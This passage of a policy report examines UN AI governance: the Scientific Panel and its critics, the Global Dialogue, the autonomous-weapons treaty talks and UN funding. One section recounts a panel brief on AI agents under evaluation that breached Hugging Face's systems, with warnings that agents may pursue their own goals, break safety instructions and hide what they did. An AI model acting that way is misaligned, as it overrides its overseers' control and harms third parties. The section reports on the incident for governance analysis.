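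| | Scientific Panel's *Preliminary Report* | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | Governments at the Bletchley summit |
| Writers | 40 members whom the Assembly appointed | More than 100 experts, with Bengio as chair |
| Role of governments | They appoint the members but do not approve the text | 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, and the experts had full discretion over content |
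| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
| Disagreement | Broad consensus, which no member has to endorse in full | Dissenting views may appear in the text |

Both reports cover jobs, biological risks, cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to individual autonomy, and conclude that methods for measuring and reducing risk are inadequate. The Scientific Panel cites the earlier report at least seven times. One of those citations supports its central argument, the "evidence dilemma", that governments need evidence before they make rules but may get it too late.

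Participants in a July discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, thought that international forums were converging on a common view of AI's risks, partly because of these two reports. But the reports share a chair and one relies on the other, so a government that doubted the first would have little reason to treat the second as independent confirmation.

The UN report does have much more on farming, schools, languages and children's rights, which matter to countries that will never train a frontier model. It also has a mandate from all 193 member states, so it is harder for a government outside the Bletchley group to dismiss it as somebody else's project.

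### Criticism of the panel

A week after the panel published its report, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argued that readers had to take the panel's independence on trust. The panel's report names the four donors but not the amounts they gave or any conditions they set. It lists the members' countries but not their employers, and it contains no declarations of interests. The paper notes that the European Medicines Agency publishes such declarations in a searchable database.

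They stressed that none of this was evidence that anyone had captured the panel. Dignum had also served on the Advisory Body, which recommended creating it, so this was not an attack from an opponent of the idea. (Their article appeared in Tech Policy Press, which has itself received grants from the Omidyar Network.)

The issue became more serious in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Ressa had told member states, in a briefing transcribed by the United Nations, that the panel was accountable "to evidence rather than to politics or profit". Published declarations would allow outsiders to check whether that is true.

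Tucker and colleagues also thought it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's findings. This complaint has a better answer, since governments do not approve the text and the panel stated in September that its findings do not need UN review or approval. The critics still wanted a firewall between the scientists and their secretariat, because Gill's office has its own policy aims.

Critics objected that the panel warned against relying on developers' own tests and then relied on such evidence itself. This is partly right. The report's case study on hacking draws heavily on announcements by Anthropic, but the critics' other example, the doubling time for software tasks, comes from METR, which does not sell AI systems.

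They also complained that the panel gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk more prominence than everyday harms, without explaining how it chose. The request for an explanation is reasonable, but the imbalance is hard to find in the text. The word "catastrophic" rarely appears, while human rights, culture and child safety fill two of the seven chapters on particular fields.

The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, called the panel redundant, saying UNESCO and the ITU already covered the subject. The panel answered in its report that no other standing UN body has a mandate to assess the science of AI regularly. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argued that the UN's approach would increase the concentration of power that worried the panel. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for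 AI*, accused the panel of obscuring the people behind AI's harms but praised a line in the report that blames design and deployment decisions.

Most of the remedies Tucker and colleagues proposed would cost little. They asked the panel to publish its method, records of its deliberations and its rules for handling disagreement, and to state how confident it is in each finding. The United Kingdom had asked for something similar in February. Two other proposals would need action by member states and the UN: a pooled fund to replace donations from individual governments, and the firewall around the secretariat.

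### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

The panel had said it would publish thematic briefs on subjects such as the environment and child safety, but it changed its first choice of subject because of a security breach. Between May and July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. AI agents are systems that can plan and act toward a goal with little supervision, and no human directed these agents' individual steps.

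*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 21 September, examined the incident as a warning about one possible route to loss of control. The Panel used disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. It found that greater capability can help a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with what people intended, to find loopholes and conceal its actions. It also argued that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

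In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow from three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three came together in this incident "in a real system, not a laboratory".

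The members did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. They said this uncertainty was not evidence that AI would stay controllable, and that stopping these agents did not prove people could stop more capable ones. This position is careful but gives governments little help in deciding how much money or effort to spend on the problem.

The brief describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems, through practices such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but it makes no recommendations and leaves the choice to governments. The public message was less restrained and could easily be mistaken for a recommendation. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News story carried by Global Issues, presented the brief as a call for action. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, said in the press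 release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) disputed the panel's reading of the incident in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a flaw in the model. In their view, talk of uncontrollable agents makes a company's mistake look like a technical mystery and draws attention away from ordinary legal liability. They also asked why the panel had chosen this case for its first brief. According to the Brookings summary of its discussion, one participant blamed OpenAI's researchers for the breach, not the agents.

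In the press release, the panel gave the company's neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default interpretation and the immediate lesson. But it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

The two readings are compatible. A company is responsible for the environment in which it tests its agents, which is one of Bengio's three conditions, and a court could hold it liable whatever the agents' goals were. The dispute is over the remedy. If better security and the threat of lawsuits would have prevented the breach, Tucker and colleagues are right that familiar tools could deal with similar cases. The panel worries about later systems, which may understand their safeguards well enough to plan around them. One incident can't settle that question, but it is a good reason to study how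 training shapes agents' goals as well as how companies secure their tests.

### Who came to Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Two other large technology meetings took place in Geneva that week, which may explain the difference.

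On any of these counts, the meeting was much more inclusive than the earlier initiatives the Advisory Body had studied. Egriselda López of El Salvador, who chaired the Dialogue with Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, said many governments were "eager to finally have a say", according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The United States, which had voted against the panel's appointment five months earlier, took part at a low level. Tanner and colleagues reported that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The EU also sent an official rather than a politician. Roberto Viola, who heads the European Commission's digital department, asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

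Developing countries mainly wanted help. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked governments to carry out their existing promises, with financing and measurable progress. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) pointed out that computing power and advanced chips are mostly in the United States and China. Even fairly rich countries therefore had some sympathy with the South Centre's demand.

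The same division appeared in the preparations, which lasted six months and drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Most governments have no frontier AI company to regulate, so they may reasonably worry more about missing AI's benefits. But they are the only participants who can make law, and their priorities will matter most in later meetings.

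The agenda's four themes were AI's opportunities and wider implications, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. Before the meeting, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) urged the organisers to avoid two days of scripted national statements. They partly succeeded, as the programme included thematic discussions and, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a moderated exchange before the closing ceremony. However, ministers and others who wanted to speak in some sessions had to apply by late May, so much of what they said was probably prepared in advance.

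### What the Dialogue produced

The Dialogue produced no negotiated agreement, and its main product was a summary by López and Tammsaar. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI has great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
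- Persistent gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment and cooperation.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work on it together.

Governments had already accepted most of this in the Global Digital Compact. The emphasis on children stands out more, and it matches Guterres's speech at the opening, though many governments were already worried about the subject.

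Surprisingly, none of the four areas of convergence is about frontier AI or loss of control, and risk appears only as something to weigh against opportunity. Safety was one of the four themes on the agenda and the first priority of most groups outside government, and the Scientific Panel had just told the meeting that nobody had reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. The co-chairs may have judged that governments were not close to agreement on safety, in which case leaving it out was honest.

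According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups asked the co-chairs to include red lines against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI and AI that makes weapons of mass destruction more dangerous. None of the four areas of convergence contains a prohibition. The groups cited as a precedent the General Assembly's US-led resolution of 2024, in which governments had accepted a call to stop using some AI systems.

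Some useful work happened around the meeting. On 8 July, 180 practitioners, officials and campaigners met at the UN's Geneva headquarters, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). They launched a project with the UN human rights office to help companies check for human rights problems while designing AI products. The project is more concrete than anything in the four areas of convergence, though companies can ignore it.

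Experts at the Brookings discussion disagreed about the meeting. Several called it a "glass-half-full outcome", and more than one saw it as the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and doubted that they would lead anywhere, given the change of leadership at the UN and the rivalry between the great powers. Tammsaar had told the ITU that Geneva should be AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that produced the UN Charter. The meeting failed by that standard, but two days of talks with no mandate to negotiate were never likely to produce a charter.

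### Whether the two bodies will last

The Scientific Panel's future is more secure than the Dialogue's. The Panel's members serve until February 2029, while the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea to chair that meeting, which left them less than seven months to prepare. The NYU researchers had hoped that governments would use the whole period between the two meetings to work on areas of agreement, but more than three months passed before the chairs were appointed.

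Williams and Cha also have a harder task than their predecessors, López and Tammsaar, who could describe the convergence they saw. The new co-chairs must get governments to agree on common priorities. If governments agree only that AI has promise and that poorer countries need help, they will have little reason to keep meeting at the UN. A narrower agreement, such as one on how to report incidents like the one at Hugging Face, would give the Dialogue a purpose that no other forum serves for all countries. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought such results would depend on cooperation between the United States and China.

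The panel has shown that it can work quickly, publishing its brief about two months after the incident ended. The brief also reached an audience. Two days after its publication, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI. According to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, Guterres had told reporters at the July launch of the *Preliminary Report* that leaders could no longer claim to lack the scientific data.

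Guterres was likely to use the panel's work, since he had asked for such a body and chosen its members. The panel's influence would be clearer if a government with no obligation to it changed a law or a safety test because of its findings. Six months after the panel's first meeting was too early to expect that. The comprehensive report in 2027 will be a fairer test, especially if the panel has published its members' interests and its method by then. A government that dislikes the findings will look first for a reason to distrust the panel's members.

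## The campaign to ban autonomous weapons by 2026

The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue are not allowed to deal with military AI, so Guterres pursued his oldest demand about AI, a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, in separate disarmament talks. In 2023 he asked governments to conclude the treaty by 2026. Unlike most of his requests on civilian AI, this one specified a legal outcome and a deadline, which governments missed.

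### From a ban to a two-part treaty

In his disarmament agenda of May 2018, *Securing Our Common Future*, Guterres offered to support states in working out new measures to keep humans in control of the use of force, and he accepted that these might be political commitments instead of law. By November he had dropped the option of political commitments. He told the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that machines with the power and discretion to take human lives were politically unacceptable and morally repugnant, and that international law should ban them. He repeated this almost word for word in a message to government experts in Geneva in March 2019.

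Guterres had held his position for five years before he set a timetable. *A New Agenda for Peace*, his policy brief of July 2023, asked states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. It would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons. In October 2023 he and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly called on states to "urgently establish new international rules" by 2026, as Atlas of Wars reported. Her support was useful because governments treat the Red Cross as a neutral authority on humanitarian law.

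The prohibition would cover, for example, a drone that flies into a city, selects people to kill and cannot be called back. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would probably fall under the regulations, because its crew can switch it on for a short time in an area with few civilians and then switch it off. Regulations could limit the targets, the area and the duration of use, and require that a person be able to intervene. A "ban on killer robots" would therefore leave many weapons with autonomous functions legal.

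Human control is the new element in this proposal, because existing law already forbids armies to use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Guterres joined the two descriptions of a prohibited weapon with "and", so a strict reader could conclude that the ban covers only weapons that fit both. At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, however, he mentioned only the lack of human control and judgment, which suggests that he thought this was enough to prohibit a weapon. He did not say how much control humans must have. An officer who approves a type of target and a search area an hour before an attack has some control over it, but does not know whom the weapon will hit.

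### A forum where one state can block

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention's rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons wanted to add a sixth. The parties had set an encouraging precedent in 1995, when they banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely.

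The parties take decisions by consensus, which means that one country can reject a proposal even if every other country supports it. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) blames this rule for the lack of progress and accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting it. The convention has produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a report in the Guardian. (The parties did adopt a protocol in 2003, but it deals with unexploded munitions left behind after a war.)

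Supporters stayed in this forum because the main military powers belong to it. A protocol that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel had all helped to write would be more likely to change how large armies fight. But membership also let each of the states with the most to lose block a protocol, and Guterres could not move the talks elsewhere.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The supporters also turned to the General Assembly, where they needed only a majority. In 2024 Austria put forward a resolution on autonomous weapons, the second in what became an annual series. All UN members can vote on each resolution twice, in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots recorded the committee's votes in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, *161 states vote against the machine at the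 UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The figures below are votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Asked Guterres to gather views and write a report |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Set up consultations in New York in 2025, open to all states |
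| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Asked the convention's parties to finish the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" |

In October 2026 the committee backed another resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support was therefore about the same as in 2023. Small changes in the totals often reflect which states were present to vote. The count rose from 161 to 166 between the two votes of 2024 because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada recorded votes in favour, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

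The opposition changed more. In the 2023 committee vote, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, while China and Israel were among those abstaining, according to Computer Weekly. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the 2024 resolution in the full Assembly, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. The United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in December 2025, and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. India was no longer among the opponents or abstainers, which was a gain for the campaign. But the new American opposition mattered more, because the convention's parties could not agree on a treaty without the United States.

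The resolutions were popular partly because they required so little of governments, and none of them opened negotiations. The draft of the 2025 resolution, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), only "noted" Guterres's calls for a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations. It also noted his remark that the work under the convention was moving in the right direction. That assessment was generous, since the talks had begun in 2014, and it gave governments a reason to keep the subject under the convention.

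The 2023 resolution gave Guterres a direct role in the process. In his 2024 report, he collected the views of governments and others and repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. The New York consultations in May 2025 let the roughly one-third of UN members outside the convention express their views, but the meetings were informal and had no power to negotiate.

On the day of the 2025 vote, the Assembly also adopted a new resolution demanding human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, which Guterres had asked for in 2023. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The opponents included four of the five recognised nuclear powers: France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

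### The arguments over a new treaty

Supporters of a ban also make a moral argument that does not depend on how well the machines work. In the 2023 debate, Egypt's delegate said that an algorithm might determine what is legal under humanitarian law but could never determine what is ethical, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Guterres made the same kind of argument when he called the weapons "morally repugnant". One counterargument is that a human still makes the moral choice by deciding to deploy the weapon. This is more convincing for a missile-defence gun than for a drone that spends hours looking for people to attack.

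The main legal objection is that states do not need a new treaty. The United States largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, and the Pentagon has set up a working group on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which also summarises the Guardian's reporting. The United Kingdom has argued that existing international law is enough.

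More than 100 states reply that autonomous weapons raise entirely new challenges. Humanitarian law requires a commander to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. If software selects the target later, the commander may have made that judgment without knowing who would be nearby. Existing law does not settle how specific the judgment must be or how long it stays valid, so a treaty would have a gap to fill. The objectors are right, though, that a treaty would not restrain a government that already ignores the law of war.

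In a related dispute about blame, supporters of a ban complain that *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, the headline of Stanciuc (2026). A state remains responsible for what its weapons do, whoever or whatever chose the target. But convicting an individual of a war crime usually requires proof of intent or knowledge, which is difficult to establish if no person chose the victim.

There are also military arguments for autonomy. A drone that loses its radio link to jamming can continue an attack only if it can find the target itself, so armies facing heavy jamming have a strong reason to automate. More precise weapons might also spare civilians, and even the sponsors of the 2025 resolution accepted that new technologies could help protect them in certain circumstances. The two-part treaty partly addresses this point, since it would prohibit only weapons without human control and allow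 other autonomous weapons under rules.

In *US, Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) reported that the United States also objected to a separate resolution on military AI, saying it risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier. The autonomous weapons proposal is much narrower. It would govern how armies use one class of weapon and would not give any institution control over AI research.

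Enforcement is a harder problem for the supporters. A software update could let a piloted drone attack by itself, so an inspector could not tell from the hardware whether it was legal. A treaty could still affect what armies buy and how they train their officers. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, but those lasers offered a much smaller military advantage than autonomous drones might, so governments gave up less by banning them.

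The sponsors of the resolutions also fear an arms race, a lower threshold for war and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned in November 2026 that the weapons could soon become widely accessible (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). A government that shares these fears may still want the weapons if it expects its rivals to build them. The supporters' best answer is a treaty that binds the rivals too, so they needed the consent of the states least willing to give it.

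Deen cites drone attacks in Ukraine and Sudan to show that the problem is urgent. Most of these attacks are weak evidence, because a drone whose pilot picks each target would not break the proposed ban. Activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in only a few cases so far, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Their rarity still gives some support for acting soon, since governments find it easier to give up a weapon before their armies depend on it.

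### The talks of 2026

A group of government experts had been drafting possible elements of a treaty. In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft, according to Stop Killer Robots. On 5 September 2026, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that the convention's 128 parties had agreed a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). This was a useful step because a ban needs a definition. However, Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described the experts' report as heavily watered down.

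The next decision was up to the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany and Italy, had called for a strict mandate to negotiate. They proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also pushed for a binding treaty within one year. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

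On the first day of the conference, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and spent the week in informal talks. The mandate then changed, according to Løvold of Lex International, a group that supports a treaty.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
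| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
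| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

In a video message, Guterres had asked the conference for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". By 2:00, supporters had given up a guarantee of binding rules, but Russia still refused to accept the word "negotiate". The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. The final text included neither a promise of binding law nor Guterres's phrase.

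Løvold and activists quoted by ABC News blame both Russia and the United States, but the evidence against Russia is stronger. As the talks ran past their deadline on Friday, The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) named Russia among the countries stalling, and Løvold attributes the last objections to Russia alone. The United States had helped to weaken earlier drafts, but it is unclear whether it would have blocked the 2:00 text by itself, since Russia's objections meant it did not have to decide.

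The parties have 2027 and 2028 to work on an instrument whose legal status is undecided. On 24 November, three days after the conference ended, Guterres was still asking the Security Council for negotiations to start urgently, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

### Why the deadline failed and what moved

In 2023, Guterres asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. They missed that target by much more than ABC News suggested when it described 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations. He asked for less as the date approached, and in his message to the review conference he urged states to "move towards negotiating" a treaty.

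Guterres made the case clearly and repeatedly, and most governments already agreed with him. His moral argument probably helped campaigners more than it worried defence ministries. He had much less to offer the few governments that disagreed, such as Russia and the United States, which want freedom to develop weapons they consider important. He could not promise them that their rivals would stop, or penalise them for missing his deadline.

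The majority also chose not to use its votes to open treaty negotiations in the General Assembly, which can do so without consensus, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. That treaty had 74 parties by October 2025, but none of the nuclear-armed states had joined. Groups of willing governments negotiated bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the convention. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the mine treaty, so the commitment of willing states can weaken too.

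Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that this depends on the outcome of the talks in 2027 and 2028 and on the supporters' political will. A treaty without the main military powers would restrain the countries that joined and might make autonomous weapons less respectable, but at least at first it would not ensure human control in the armies most likely to use these weapons on a large scale.

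The parties did agree on a definition, and their task changed from listing the elements of an instrument to elaborating the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she accepted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The second view seems more accurate, because any party can still insist that the instrument be non-binding, or reject it entirely.

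Guterres's contribution to this progress is hard to measure. Campaigners, the Red Cross and governments such as Austria's had their own reasons to want a treaty. The convention also holds a review conference every five years, so the parties would have faced a decision in 2026 even without him. His deadline probably gave supporters a shared target and made it harder for governments to describe another year of discussion as success. The parties chose the new date of 2028 themselves, but they have not promised binding rules by then.

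## What staff, money and company pledges followed

Guterres had more freedom to build up the UN's own work on AI than to secure a treaty on autonomous weapons, which needed the consent of governments that did not want one. He could appoint staff, seek donations and appeal directly to companies, but member states and donors decided how much he could spend, and they gave him very little.

### The Technology Envoy's office

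In 2018, Guterres first said he would appoint a technology envoy. A year later, the Panel on Digital Cooperation suggested that an envoy could spot distant problems early and provide "light-touch coordination", according to the United Nations' *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*. He filled the post in 2021, but his first appointee did not stay long, and Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian diplomat, took over in 2022.

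Donors paid for the office, including Gill's post. Between January 2021 and November 2024 it received $5.27 million in voluntary contributions, or about $1.4 million a year, according to *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), a report by the UN General Assembly's budget advisers. The European Union gave $1.79 million and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity that funds work on AI, gave $1.5 million, together more than 60 percent of the total.

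At the end of November 2024, the office listed 11 positions, two of them vacant. Three of the nine staff were junior professional officers, who are usually sponsored by their own governments. The team had recently hosted the Advisory Body's secretariat and run its survey on AI risks, so it had done a lot with its money. But it could not plan far ahead, because losing either main donor would have removed a large part of its income.

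### Six posts instead of sixteen

The Global Digital Compact gave Guterres a chance to move the office onto the UN's regular budget. He proposed an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies with 16 posts, six from the existing office and ten new. It would cost $2.69 million in 2025 and $3.44 million in 2026.

The budget advisers accepted the six existing posts and opposed all ten new ones. They wanted a clearer account of what the office would coordinate, because the UN already had at least five groups coordinating work on digital technology or related subjects. A 2021 survey of more than 40 UN bodies had drawn more than 500 submissions about their digital activities. Guterres's officials replied that none of the existing groups had a mandate covering every sector. Both sides had a point, because work spread across so many groups needs a coordinator, but adding another office might not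 improve coordination.

The Assembly's budget committee followed the advice, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future* records that the British delegate had said he was disappointed by the cuts the advisers recommended to Guterres's wider package for the Pact for the Future. The American delegate also supported the Pact and the Compact, but regretted that the proposal had arrived so late in the session. The new office opened on 1 January 2025, a week after the Assembly's decision (United Nations' *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025)).

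The advisers had told Guterres to reassess the office's needs in his next budget proposal. By then the UN was short of cash and he was trying to shrink the Secretariat, which made it a bad time to ask for ten more people to work on technology. His revised proposal for 2026 left 11,594 posts on the regular budget, nearly a fifth fewer than in 2025, according to the United Nations.

Guterres had proposed cutting the budget by 15 percent, a figure he calculated before the UN's usual adjustments for inflation and exchange rates. IISD reported that the final budget was $270 million below that of 2025, which is a drop of about 7 percent. The loss of posts was therefore a more serious problem for a new office than the fall in the total budget.

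### Donations for the new bodies

Gill also chairs the steering committee of the Digital Cooperation Fund, a UN trust fund that opened in 2023. The fund had received $8.58 million by the end of 2025, according to the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). The Gates Foundation was the largest of its 12 donors, with $2 million, and private charities provided nearly half the total. Nine of the donors were governments, not including the United States or China, and none was an AI company.

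Only part of this money was for AI. The trust fund also supports open-source software, a network of mayors, and safeguards for digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments). By the end of 2025 it had transferred $1.76 million to the digital office and its predecessor. The $902,000 it transferred in 2025 equalled a third of the regular budget Guterres had requested for the office that year.

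The trust fund helped to pay for the Advisory Body's secretariat, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2025). It then financed a project to keep experts and officials engaged between the Compact in September 2024 and resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The fund's next annual report, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), credits this project with contributing to the resolution. The claim is plausible, but the report is also an appeal to donors, and governments had already promised to create the two bodies that the resolution established.

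Donors committed little new money after the resolution. One additional grant of $400,000 from the Omidyar Network raised total commitments from $8.2 million in April 2025 to $8.6 million in March 2026. In 2025 the trust fund passed on about twice as much as it received. Germany, Japan and Spain did help pay for one specific piece of work, the Scientific Panel's first report.

In 2026 the trust fund was seeking contributions for the Scientific Panel and for "a limited number" of people from developing countries to travel to the Global Dialogue. The Dialogue is open to every country, but a campaigner or junior official from a poor country may be able to attend only if a donor pays for the trip.

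### The proposed Global Fund for AI

Guterres's largest financial proposal was the Global Fund for AI, which the Advisory Body had recommended to help poorer countries use and adapt the technology. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, which he sent to the Assembly in July 2025, proposed an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion.

The report sorts countries into five tiers by their ability to use and develop AI. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet, little usable data and few experts, and most have no national AI strategy. In tier 1, universities or government agencies have basic computing equipment, and officials are trying out AI in fields such as health and farming. The Global Fund would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. It would pay for training, computing power, local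 data and the adaptation of existing models, so it would not make any of them a competitor in frontier AI.

The case for public money is strongest in these countries, because private investors expect low returns there. A 2025 summit resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund for Africa, but even if it reached all 54 African states, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from it or similar schemes. Guterres also warned that some funds had been announced without a clear source of money, and his own proposal lacked one too.

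He suggested that donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives run the Global Fund together, and that independent experts assess the projects. The Fund would publish its contributions and decisions, and close once it had met its goals. The report lists several ways to raise the money, each with an obvious difficulty.

| Option | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Governments and charities pay into a common pool | Many governments are cutting aid |
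| Contributions from technology platforms | Companies donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of relevant transactions | Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion to $10 trillion of transactions |
| Contributions from digital asset exchanges | Exchanges donate a small part of each transaction | Income would rise and fall with trading |
| Development bonds | Donors make long-term pledges, and investors provide the money at once | Computers could be obsolete before donors finish paying |
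| Debt swaps | Creditors cancel debt if the borrower invests an equivalent sum in AI | The borrower must still find the money in its own budget |
| Joint finance with development banks | Banks lend alongside the Global Fund's grants | Poor countries could take on more debt |

The precedents are less encouraging than they look. A charge on airline tickets has raised more than $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health agency, since 2006. But governments required passengers to pay it, while technology companies could refuse to contribute to an AI fund. Unitaid also took almost two decades to raise that money, which is less than Guterres initially wanted for AI. Bonds nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in their first five years. They worked because donor governments had made legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and Guterres would need similar pledges before he could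 sell bonds for AI.

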